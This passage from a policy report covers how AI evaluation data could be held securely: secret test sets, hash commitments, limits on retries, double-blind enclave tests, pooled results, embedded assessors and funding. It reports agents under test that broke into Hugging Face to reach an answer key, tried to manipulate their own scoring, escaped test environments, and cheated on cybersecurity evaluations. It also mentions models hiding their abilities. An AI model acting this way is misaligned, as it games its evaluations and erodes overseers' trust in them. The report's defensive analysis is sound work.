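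NIST first runs the software on a few sample images to check that it behaves as it did on the developer's machines, then runs it on the secret images. The software must not try to contact any server, according to *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). If it does, NIST stops all of the developer's tests and deletes its reports. NIST publishes error rates under the developer's name for whole collections, types of image and groups of people. Grother told GCN (2018), a trade publication on government technology, that secret images are the "gold standard" because they reduce the opportunities to cheat.

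The arrangement has produced findings that developers had little reason to publish about themselves. In 2019, NIST used more than 18 million images to measure how the accuracy of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers differed between demographic groups.

NIST's custody of the images is a better model for AI safety than its custody of the software. Face recognition programs run on an ordinary cluster of computers, and a stolen program would do limited harm. A frontier model needs much more expensive hardware, and its developer would worry that a second copy would give thieves another place to steal it from. NIST also promises confidentiality only as far as federal law allows.

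### Checking a test that outsiders can't read

If a custodian reports that a model failed 12% of a secret test, outsiders can't tell whether the questions were fair, whether the answers were right, or whether the custodian changed the test after seeing which models did badly. The worry is reasonable, since many of the problems in FrontierMath are faulty.

In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) try to make up for keeping their questions secret by publishing nearly everything else. Their company, Iterate.ai, tests AI systems on office work with 128 secret tasks. It has released its algorithms, its request format and its rules for handling failed responses, and the people who decide whether to rerun a task can't see whether the answer was correct. The published procedure helps explain some odd results. The same model scored 26.12 on one hosting company's servers and 62.25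 on another's. A later check found that the first host rejected requests with more than four images, although the test needed thirteen, and that the second cut long answers short. Without that detail, a reader might have blamed the model. Stenstrom and colleagues still list as a risk that readers can't disprove a private result, and they are right, because a test with a well-described procedure can still contain badly written questions.

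An outside auditor can check the questions directly without reading the whole test. If 25 of 500 answers in the key are wrong, a random sample of 60 questions has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But the auditor also has to recognise the error, which may take an expert several hours in advanced mathematics or virology, and every extra reader could leak what they read.

Custodians can also release samples. A public lottery should choose them, because custodians would be tempted to pick good ones. Retired questions are better still, because a custodian can publish them all with the models' answers and let anyone re-mark the old test. But this check comes late, and the custodian could have lowered its standards since then.

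A cryptographic commitment guards against tampering while the questions are secret. It uses a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. Before the first test, the custodian adds a long random string to each question and its answer, and publishes the fingerprints. The random string stops outsiders from checking guesses at a question against its fingerprint. When the custodian retires a question, it reveals the text and the string so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nothing has changed. Each question has its own fingerprint, so the custodian can reveal one without revealing the rest.

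The commitment does not prove that the questions were good or that nobody else had read them. It also makes honest corrections visible, which is useful as long as the custodian explains each one. The lottery and the commitment work best together. If the custodian publishes the fingerprints before the lottery, it can't replace the sampled questions with better ones.

### Fifty tries at the same test

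Even a perfectly secret test becomes less reliable when developers take it many times. Suppose it has $n = 500$ questions and a model would get half of all such questions right, so that its true score is $p = 0.5$. The luck of which questions are in the test gives its score a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.0224$$

or about 2.2 points. Now suppose a developer submits $k$ versions of the model, none better than the others, and reports only the best score. If the luck of each try is independent, that score will on average be about $50 + 2.24\,m_k$, where $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 50 tries, $m_k$ is about 2.25, so the developer can expect to report about 55% without having improved anything.

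| Tries | Average best score | Chance that at least one try reaches 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 4% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 13% |
| 50 | 55.0% | 51% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 76% |

In a test of dangerous skills, where a low score looks better, the same developer could expect to report about 45%.

Assuming that the scores are independent overstates the gain from luck, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions right. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the gain from 50 tries halves to about 2.5 points. But a developer can also keep each change that raised the score and build on it, which may gain more than luck alone. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. The arena ranks models by users' votes, so the figures in the table don't apply to it directly, but picking the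 best of many results inflates a ranking in the same way.

A custodian can use this arithmetic to limit the number of tries. If it will tolerate an average gain of two points on 500 questions, it can allow three. NIST's rule of one submission every four months also allows three a year, and Grother and colleagues give tuning as one reason for it, along with the cost of computing. But after five years at that rate with the same questions, a developer would have had 15 tries and an average gain of nearly four points, so the limit should cover the life of a question set, not just each year. Adding questions reduces the gain slowly, because the standard error falls only with the square root of their number. The custodian would need about 3,200 questions to hold the average gain from 50 tries to two points.

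A custodian can also publish the result of every try. NIST states in its agreement that it will publish all results, which makes it hard for a developer to show only its luckiest one. New participants in NIST's test of searching for a face among many must also first reach a minimum accuracy in the simpler task of comparing two faces, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). An AI custodian could similarly ask for a minimum score on a public practice set, so that developers use their private tries on finished models.

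How much a developer learns from each try also matters. Suppose the 500 questions each have four options and the custodian reports which answers were right. A developer can answer A throughout, then B, then C, and after three tries it has the whole answer key. If the custodian reports only the total, the developer can still change one answer at a time and watch the total, but that takes hundreds of tries. Rounding the score to the nearest five percentage points, or 25 questions, hides most single changes. AILuminate's five grades have a similar effect. However, a developer who wants to repair a dangerous failure learns little about it from such a coarse score, so the custodian may need to describe the type of failure in words.

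A custodian can limit how long each question is in use by rotating the test set. If it replaces the oldest 100 of 500 questions every quarter, no question stays in use for more than 15 months, and it can use the remaining 400 to compare each version of the test with the last. New questions also help show whether a high score was luck. If 50 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of about 50%, the best may score 55% by chance, but it should fall back to about 50% on a fresh set. Rotation requires a steady supply of good new questions, which are expensive.

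### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a technical answer to the double secrecy problem. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused prompts that MLCommons had reserved for AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, provided the program PySyft to coordinate the exchange.

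The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. Each processor also has a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. That party can switch it off but has no other special power.
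2. Each side requests the signed fingerprint and compares it with that of the software it expects.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
4. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. The developer provides the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator provides the prompts and the code for the test.
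5. Each side reviews the other's code. A party can black out passages that contain trade secrets, and a checking tool confirms that these use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they have agreed should get them. The operator then shuts it down.

In OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Trask and colleagues report that the evaluators never saw Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. The prompts came from AILuminate and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff judged the responses. The paper gives no safety score, so the pilot is evidence about the method rather than about Gemini's safety.

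The evaluators still had to trust several parties. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip makers won't work together against its users. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so it ran the machines that processed the prompts AVERI wanted to hide from it. Google's services also checked the signatures on the fingerprints, and outsiders could not fully rebuild part of Google's system software to confirm that a fingerprint matched the published code. Google ran Gemini with some proprietary functions because replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that nobody outside Google could inspect all the code.

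The hardware may also be vulnerable. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract signing keys from Intel processors with this kind of protection. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a cloud company has. Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see" the prompts is therefore too strong, though there is no sign that Google looked at them. A trial on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

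Under the mutual privacy argument, the pilot is a partial solution. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK institute used the same software on GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Bucknall and colleagues criticised that trial because the evaluator could see the model's architecture. In 2026 Google hid more of its code, and AVERI could check less of it. Full assurance that the code would not leak AVERI's prompts required information that Google wanted to keep private, so the first overlap in the definition remained.

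The method also covers only some of what evaluators need. Running fixed prompts does not let them study a model's inner workings or training data, and a signed fingerprint does not prove that customers will get the same version. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that keeping the questions secret also prevents a developer from training a model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely, only on the specific tasks in the test.

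Secrecy can make a test worse as well. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from better access to the model, and that their independence may justify some duplicated effort. Mistakes are also harder to catch in a double-blind test. If a formatting error makes a model look safer than it is, the engineers most likely to recognise the problem can't see the responses.

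Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the extra load at less than 5% and say most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and reviewing code. However, the pilot's model fitted on a single NVIDIA chip, and the largest models would need many linked enclaves, a setup they leave for future work.

Bucknall and colleagues also consider using a neutral intermediary who can see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control. Even with an enclave, a custodian would still be needed to commission the questions, count the attempts and decide who receives the results. But the enclave would let the custodian do this without holding the model's weights, which removes the main reason a frontier developer would refuse the arrangement NIST uses.

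### Where the answer key is kept

An enclave protects a test only while the test is running. A custodian has to protect its answer key from the models it tests as well as from their developers, because in 2026 AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face over a benchmark.

The answer key should not be on a general hosting site or any system that the test machines can reach. A custodian can store the questions and answers separately, release only the questions for a run, and mark the model's responses on a computer with no outside connection. Models may target the marking system as well as the key. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that after finding the answers, the agents went on to try to understand and manipulate the system that would score them.

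Cotra also called it a "losing battle" to rely only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months. If she is right, a custodian should plan for some attempts to succeed, and it is important that it hears about them promptly. OpenAI has said its teams saw agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, two months before the events the outside investigators mostly examined. Requiring developers to report any attempt to reach a key, even a failed one, would give the custodian time to move the key or suspend the test.

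The custodian should then tell the host of the data, the benchmark's makers and every developer with a score on the same questions, and put a public note beside any score that may be affected. It should also ask the developer what happened to the agents' logs. If the logs contain the answers, later training a model on them would contaminate the test, even if nobody meant to cheat. Unless the developer can show that it has deleted or isolated the logs, the safest course is to retire the questions.

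Custodians could receive many of these notices. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* reports that every model the UK institute tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity evaluations. Developers could report attempts that stayed inside the test environment as a regular count, as with other minor near misses, but they should report at once any that reached a stored key or someone else's computer. The public note should name the affected scores but not where the answers were found, at least until the custodian has retired the questions.

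## Pooling evaluation results and deciding who may see them

### What makes scores comparable

Pooled results are useful only if a gap between two scores reflects a difference between the models, and often it reflects a difference in how they were tested. Developers used to report scores for most new models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, but they ran it in different ways, so the percentages weren't directly comparable. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks with a planning tool, then ran Claude 4 on all 500 without it. OpenAI reported its scores on 477 tasks, and Google averaged ten runs of Gemini 3.

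Missing tasks alone can change a ranking. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and a model solves 350 of the 477 with recorded results, or 73.4%. Its score on the full test would be 70.0% if it failed the other 23 and 74.6% if it solved them all, so it could be better or worse than a rival that scored 72% on all 500. A custodian needs to know which runs are missing and why, because a run that timed out may be a failure by the model, while a server crash is not evidence about the model.

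The number of attempts can matter far more. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A developer that averages the five tries will report about 30%, and one that counts any success will report about 83%. Both figures are legitimate, but they describe different kinds of use. Canada's industry department, ISED, asks evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to state which kind they are testing. A single try may represent an ordinary user, but someone who wants dangerous help can rephrase the same request hundreds of times.

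Each record also needs to show the exact model version, the prompts and tools the model received, and whether its safeguards were on. A pool should keep scores with safeguards separate from scores without them. If another AI model scored the results, ISED wants evaluators to report that model's version and instructions, and how thoroughly people checked its work.

How far a reassuring result can be trusted depends on how much access the evaluators had to the model. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, with little information about the model. At the middle level they also see some of its internal signals, and at the highest they can inspect the whole model and retrain it. Evaluators who find no dangerous ability at the lowest level may have missed one that retraining would have exposed. If a pool stored only "not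 found", its users couldn't tell which level of access the result was based on.

Even identical procedures leave some uncertainty. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly might not be any better. If both models answered the same questions, however, researchers can compare them question by question, which sometimes reveals a real difference even when the intervals overlap. A custodian should therefore collect individual answers as well as totals.

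### Common formats and what to leave out

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format for these details, built by the EvalEval coalition of AI evaluation researchers. Each record lists who ran the test, the model and settings they used, how they calculated the score and, if available, the individual outputs. The format covers results from public rankings, research papers and test logs. Its designers gathered structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110, including benchmark builders and people who work in industry.

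A format can't recover settings that a developer never disclosed, so records from system cards may have many blanks. The blanks still show readers which comparisons are unsafe. A custodian could refuse any record that lacked the model version or the number of attempts, though a strict rule would discourage deposits. To remove a difference in settings rather than just record it, somebody has to run the models in the same way, as the UK AI Security Institute did. An evaluator can also run each model twice, once with a standard set of tools and once with the developer's preferred set, and report both scores.

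ISED recommends openness by default but would withhold three kinds of material: dangerous datasets, methods of bypassing safeguards, and test questions that could leak into training. Evaluators would publish how they made and checked a dangerous dataset instead of the dataset itself, perhaps with invented examples. ISED would also give the public enough to understand the result, while trusted bodies such as governments could get sensitive details under controls, and developers might need the full account of a weakness to repair it.

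This is sensible, but it lets each evaluator decide who counts as trusted. Two evaluators could treat the same university group differently, and the group would have nowhere to appeal. A custodian could apply one published rule to everybody.

### Five levels of access

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most complete version of such a rule, and it would suit a custodian as well as an evaluator. It is a form of graded access, in which different users see different levels of detail:

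| Level | Contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Full findings | The whole report and record, with confidential material | The company under assessment, the body that supervises evaluators, and regulators or courts that may have to act |
| Findings for one dispute | Only the parts that bear on the disagreement | The arbitrator or expert panel that handles it |
| Findings for a deployer | How the system performs in a particular use | The developer and the company using the model, each without the other's secrets, and insurers |
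| Aggregates | Anonymous patterns across many evaluations, such as recurring failures | Standards bodies, certifiers, legislators and the public |
| Public statement | What the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits | Everyone |

A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases would learn how often the model misses one, but not how the developer trained it. The finding would apply only to that version of the model and that use. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to reassess a model after an update, and they note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. Much of any pool would therefore describe models that customers have stopped using.

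Two bodies would handle disputes. If a developer refused to hand over logs, it could offer other evidence, and an arbitration authority would make a final, legally binding decision on whether that was enough. If the developer accepted the evidence but disputed the conclusion, a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work would give a second opinion. Unresolved disagreements would stay visible in the record. A custodian could use the same arbitrator for requests to see its files, since it would otherwise be judging complaints about its own refusals.

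The scheme also depends on letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence". Suppose an evaluator asks for the logs of 100 runs and the developer supplies 60, none of which contains an escape attempt. The share of all 100 runs with an attempt could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. An evaluator that could only pass or fail the model would probably pass it. A third verdict prevents this, but it deters developers from withholding logs only if regulators and customers treat it as worse than a pass. Evaluators might also use it to avoid an unpopular conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues would limit this by having evaluators state before testing what evidence they need.

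The scheme has no access level for academic researchers who want to rerun an analysis. They would get only aggregates and public statements, like everybody else, although they are the most likely to catch a mistake in the full record. A custodian would need to add a level that gives them supervised access to logs.

### What an average can reveal

Aggregates sound safe to publish, but in a small group they often aren't. Suppose five developers average 40 on a test. One leaves the pool, and the remaining four, whose scores haven't changed, average 45. Anyone can then work out the score of the developer that left:

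$$5 \times 40 - 4 \times 45 = 200 - 180 = 20$$

Rounding gives little protection. If the custodian had rounded both averages to whole numbers, the missing score would still lie between 15.5 and 24.5.

A custodian could refuse to publish an average of fewer than five scores, which would block the second figure. But if six developers took part and one left, both averages would satisfy the rule, and the same subtraction would still reveal the score of the one that left. The custodian therefore has to check changes in membership as well as group size. It could hold back a new average until at least three developers had joined or left, because if only two left, each could subtract its own score to find the other's. There are so few frontier developers that readers might then wait years for the next figure.

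Delaying the release of results makes a leak less harmful but doesn't prevent it. A developer may not mind if rivals learn how a retired model performed. But when new models appear every two months, a year-old average is little help to a hospital choosing a model today.

The custodian can also add a random error to each average before publishing it. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the subtraction magnifies them:

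$$\sqrt{(5 \times 2)^2 + (4 \times 2)^2} \approx 12.8$$

An outsider's estimate of the missing score would then typically be off by about 13 points, while the published averages would be off by only about 2. This works quite well for a single pair of figures. But if the custodian published the same average every month with a new error, outsiders could average the errors out, so the custodian should draw the error once and reuse it.

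A formal privacy guarantee can make a small group's average much less accurate. Differential privacy, the standard method, adds random noise to limit how much any one participant can affect the probability of a published result. A number $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. If five developers each contribute a score from 0 to 100, one of them can move the average by up to 20 points. At the common setting of $\varepsilon = 1$, the usual form of noise would have a standard deviation of about 28 points, making the average useless. With scores from 500 hospitals on the same scale, the standard deviation would be about 0.3 points.

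Averages therefore work better for large groups of deployers than for frontier developers. With frontier developers, a custodian should probably publish each company's scores by name, as NIST does for face recognition, or describe common failures without numbers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors publish

In September 2026, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators see much more than outsiders usually do, so their reports could be among the most valuable in a pool, depending on what the companies let them publish.

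Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't make everything public itself because some of the information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

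Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but, to avoid helping rival developers, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

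An earlier review had no redactions, even though its terms were worse. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers had worked only from an internal version of the company's risk report. The likeliest explanation for the later redactions is that METR had by then seen far more secrets. Deeper access can improve an evaluator's judgement but make it harder for readers to check.

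The redactions do not seem to have suppressed disagreement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods before publication and a way to resolve disputes. Two of the assessors have set out their own terms in more detail, Transluce in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,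 quotes:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | Confidential information, on request, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
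| Further limits | No veto for the company | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

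Anthropic's arrangement gives wider access, but its right to redact is at least as broad as OpenAI's. Apollo has the most useful single promise, which rules out redactions that only spare the company embarrassment. But an unfavourable finding usually rests on confidential evidence, which OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. A developer's unreleased models may be its most capable, and Transluce will be able to test at least one of them. If that model behaves badly, the full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public won't see the result. The same committee, which Transluce calls independent, hears disputes about access and redactions. It is part of OpenAI's governance, unlike the arbitrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

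Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. That right helps readers judge how far to trust a conclusion, although it can't replace the missing evidence.

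### Depositing the assessors' reports

The public versions of these reports could go to a custodian at once. The full versions would need the developers' consent, because they contain information that assessors received in confidence. A developer might agree if the custodian promised not to share the full reports with the developer's rivals, which would rule out an exchange that rivals own. Approved readers could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusions.

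The custodian could also set a date for releasing redacted passages, which the current terms let developers withhold for as long as they wish. Anthropic's stated worry about helping competitors should fade as its methods age, so the passages might become public after two years unless an arbitrator agreed to an extension.

The reports would still be hard to compare because they cover different subjects. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Apollo is asking whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce is examining the quality of OpenAI's own tests. A custodian could store these reports with METR's work at Anthropic, but nobody could use them to rank the two companies.

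METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) offers a better model for comparison. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each developer, asked which non-public details it could publish, and then released one public report covering them all. This is a simple form of graded access, with two levels and a veto for each developer over its own secrets. METR intends to repeat the process periodically instead of tying it to product launches, which should reduce the pressure of release dates.

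### How clinical trial repositories decide

For more than ten years, outside researchers have been able to apply for sensitive data from drug companies. In the early 2010s, critics accused these companies of hiding unfavourable trial results, and several agreed to share anonymised records of individual patients. Researchers apply with an analysis plan. If accepted, they sign an agreement and usually work on the repository's computers, from which they can take their results but not the patients' records.

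The three best-known repositories of clinical trial data give companies different amounts of control over access. GSK opened ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com in 2013, and other companies soon joined. An independent panel judges the science in each request, but a company can still decline it, for example if it sees a competitive risk. At the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) project, Johnson & Johnson gave the university the final decision on requests for its trial data. Vivli, a non-profit that opened its platform in 2018, lets each contributor review requests itself or leave them to Vivli's panel.

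Vazquez, Gouraud and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of available studies and dissemination of research using major clinical data sharing platforms*, counted what came of the requests:

| Repository | Who can refuse | Studies listed | Requests approved | Approved requests that led to a journal article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | The panel, and the company on limited grounds | 2,897 | 313 | 61 (19.5%) |
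| YODA | Yale, for Johnson & Johnson's trials | 395 | 159 | 27 (17.0%) |
| Vivli | The contributor or the panel, as the contributor chooses | 5,426 | 84 | 4 (4.8%) |

Across these three and a similar scheme at Bristol Myers Squibb, researchers had made 1,201 requests. The repositories had approved 586, or 49%, and 95 of those had led to a journal article. Some of the other requests were pending or had been withdrawn rather than refused. The publication count also slightly understates how many approved requests will lead to articles, especially at Vivli, because many researchers had only recently received their data. Two people who help to run YODA co-wrote the study, though its figures don't make YODA look good.

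YODA is good evidence that a company will deposit valuable data without keeping a veto over each request. But the figures don't show that independent decisions lead to more research. YODA's publication rate is slightly lower than that of ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, where companies can refuse requests, and the repositories differ in age and in the trials they hold. A panel also cannot grant access to trials that a company never lists, so an independent panel for AI evaluation data would need a separate rule on what developers must deposit.

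The low use of the data is a more awkward result. Only 4 of the 586 approved requests were for repeating or confirming an earlier analysis, although supporters of sharing often argue that it lets outsiders check a company's claims. Researchers probably get more credit for a new finding than for confirming an old one. Access also commonly takes months, much of it spent on legal agreements, and an AI developer could release two or three new models in that time.

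Some of the delay is avoidable. A custodian of AI evaluation results could approve researchers and their institutions in advance, under a standard contract, and then review only the question they wanted to study. Companies could object to a conflict of interest within a fixed number of days, but an arbitrator would rule on the objection. This would work less well for logs that describe how to defeat a safeguard, because the custodian would have to examine each request closely.

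YODA's first project suggests how to get data checked when few people volunteer. In 2011 Medtronic, which makes medical devices, agreed to give Yale its trial data on a bone-growth product for spinal surgery. Yale commissioned two research teams to analyse the data separately. In 2013 both reported that the product had little or no clinical advantage over the usual bone graft. An AI custodian could do the same for a few deposited evaluations each year, chosen by lottery so that no developer knew in advance whose logs the teams would read.

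## Who pays, and what happens when a custodian closes or is sold

A custodian needs funding for longer than most grants last. Someone has to keep writing new test questions as the old ones become less useful, and developers have little reason to confide near misses to a body that may close next year. Whoever funds the custodian can also influence what it does with the data.

### How money becomes control

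A funder can influence a custodian without giving it orders. If two bodies offer to hold near-miss reports, a developer can choose to pay the one that promises to publish less. It can keep the contract short, so that the custodian hesitates to publish an embarrassing analysis shortly before renewal. It can earmark its money, for example for test questions about biological weapons but not about deception, which shapes the collection without changing any scores. Commissioning a whole test is an extreme form of earmarking, and is how OpenAI came to own FrontierMath's questions. A funder can also threaten to leave, and a custodian that relies on it for half its budget may comply without being threatened.

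Kalkar and colleagues take the credit rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid an agency to rate how safe the securities were, and could go to another agency if the first refused to give the top grade, AAA. Investors relied on these grades, but the official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded to junk 73% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The agencies' models also contributed, because they underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

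A custodian that issues no ratings can't inflate them, but it still makes decisions that depositors care about, such as how many tries a developer gets at a test, how much of a near miss to publish and which researchers may read the logs. Custodians that compete for developers would have a reason to soften their rules, as competing trustees would. They resemble rating agencies most when they hold test sets, because a score on a secret test works much like a rating. The resemblance is weaker for near-miss reports, where developers should get some secrecy. A law that named a single custodian would stop developers from shopping around, though any developer that paid voluntarily could still threaten to stop paying.

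### Five sources of money

| Source | Example | Who pays | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors | Listed companies and brokers | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves the budget, and Congress |
| User fees | The Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs | Drug companies | Congress, which has to renew the fees every five years |
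| Irrevocable trust | Oversight Board | Meta | Meta, once the money already in the trust runs out |
| Joint public and industry money | Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | Either side |
| Philanthropy | METR | Foundations and other donors | Each donor, when its grant ends |

The PCAOB has the most secure income of the five on paper. Congress set it up as a non-profit corporation in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its money comes from a levy on the companies being audited, not on the auditors it inspects, and a company that doesn't pay faces legal action. In a letter to the board, Senators Warren and Whitehouse cited deficiencies it had found in 46% of the audits it inspected in one year, across more than 200 firms.

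But the levy did not protect the board from the government. The SEC replaced the board's members in 2021, after senators complained that it had grown too lenient, and since 2025 has again replaced all but one member. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a clause abolishing the board, but the Senate removed the clause. According to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*, the SEC then approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, down 9.4%, and a levy of $306 million, down 18.4%. The chair's pay fell by 52%. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, who called control of the budget part of a "crucial check" on the board and likened the levy to a tax.

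CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that in the next inspection results, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest audit firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have been between 14% and 17%, and the article estimates the probability that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. Its author suspects that the inspectors, or the officials above them, have become lax, but admits that this is speculation, and the firms may have improved. Either way, a levy moves control from the people who pay it to the people who set the amount. To protect a custodian, a legislature would have to write the levy formula into law and approve several years' funding at once.

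User fees have a longer record. Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) towards the review of their own products since 1992, and the fees now cover most of the cost. In return, the FDA agrees deadlines with the industry each time the fees are renewed. Reviews that often took more than two years now usually take about one. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis. If the analysis was right, companies had gained some influence over the reviews without choosing the reviewer or buying any particular decision.

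Charging for each near-miss report would punish the developers that file the most. Per-use fees suit test sets better, although a custodian paid for each attempt would have a reason to allow too many. A flat yearly fee based on a developer's size avoids both problems.

Meta's trust for its Oversight Board began with $130 million, meant to last six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and Meta can't end a contract without the consent of trustees who serve fixed terms. This seems to have left the board free to criticise Meta. It has overturned many of the company's content decisions, and in 2025 it complained that Meta had rushed changes to its moderation rules. However, the trust is irrevocable only for money Meta has already paid in. Meta has added money since, most recently in 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on the company's goodwill.

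The Health Effects Institute has done work close to a custodian's. In the 1990s two American studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised confidentiality to participants in one of the studies, so it let a team chosen by the institute reanalyse the records in private. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, although the vehicle makers that paid for about half of the institute's core work would probably have preferred a different answer. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the institute's independence to its separate committees for choosing and reviewing research, neither of which answers to the sponsors. This is only one success, but the dispute was much like those an AI custodian would face.

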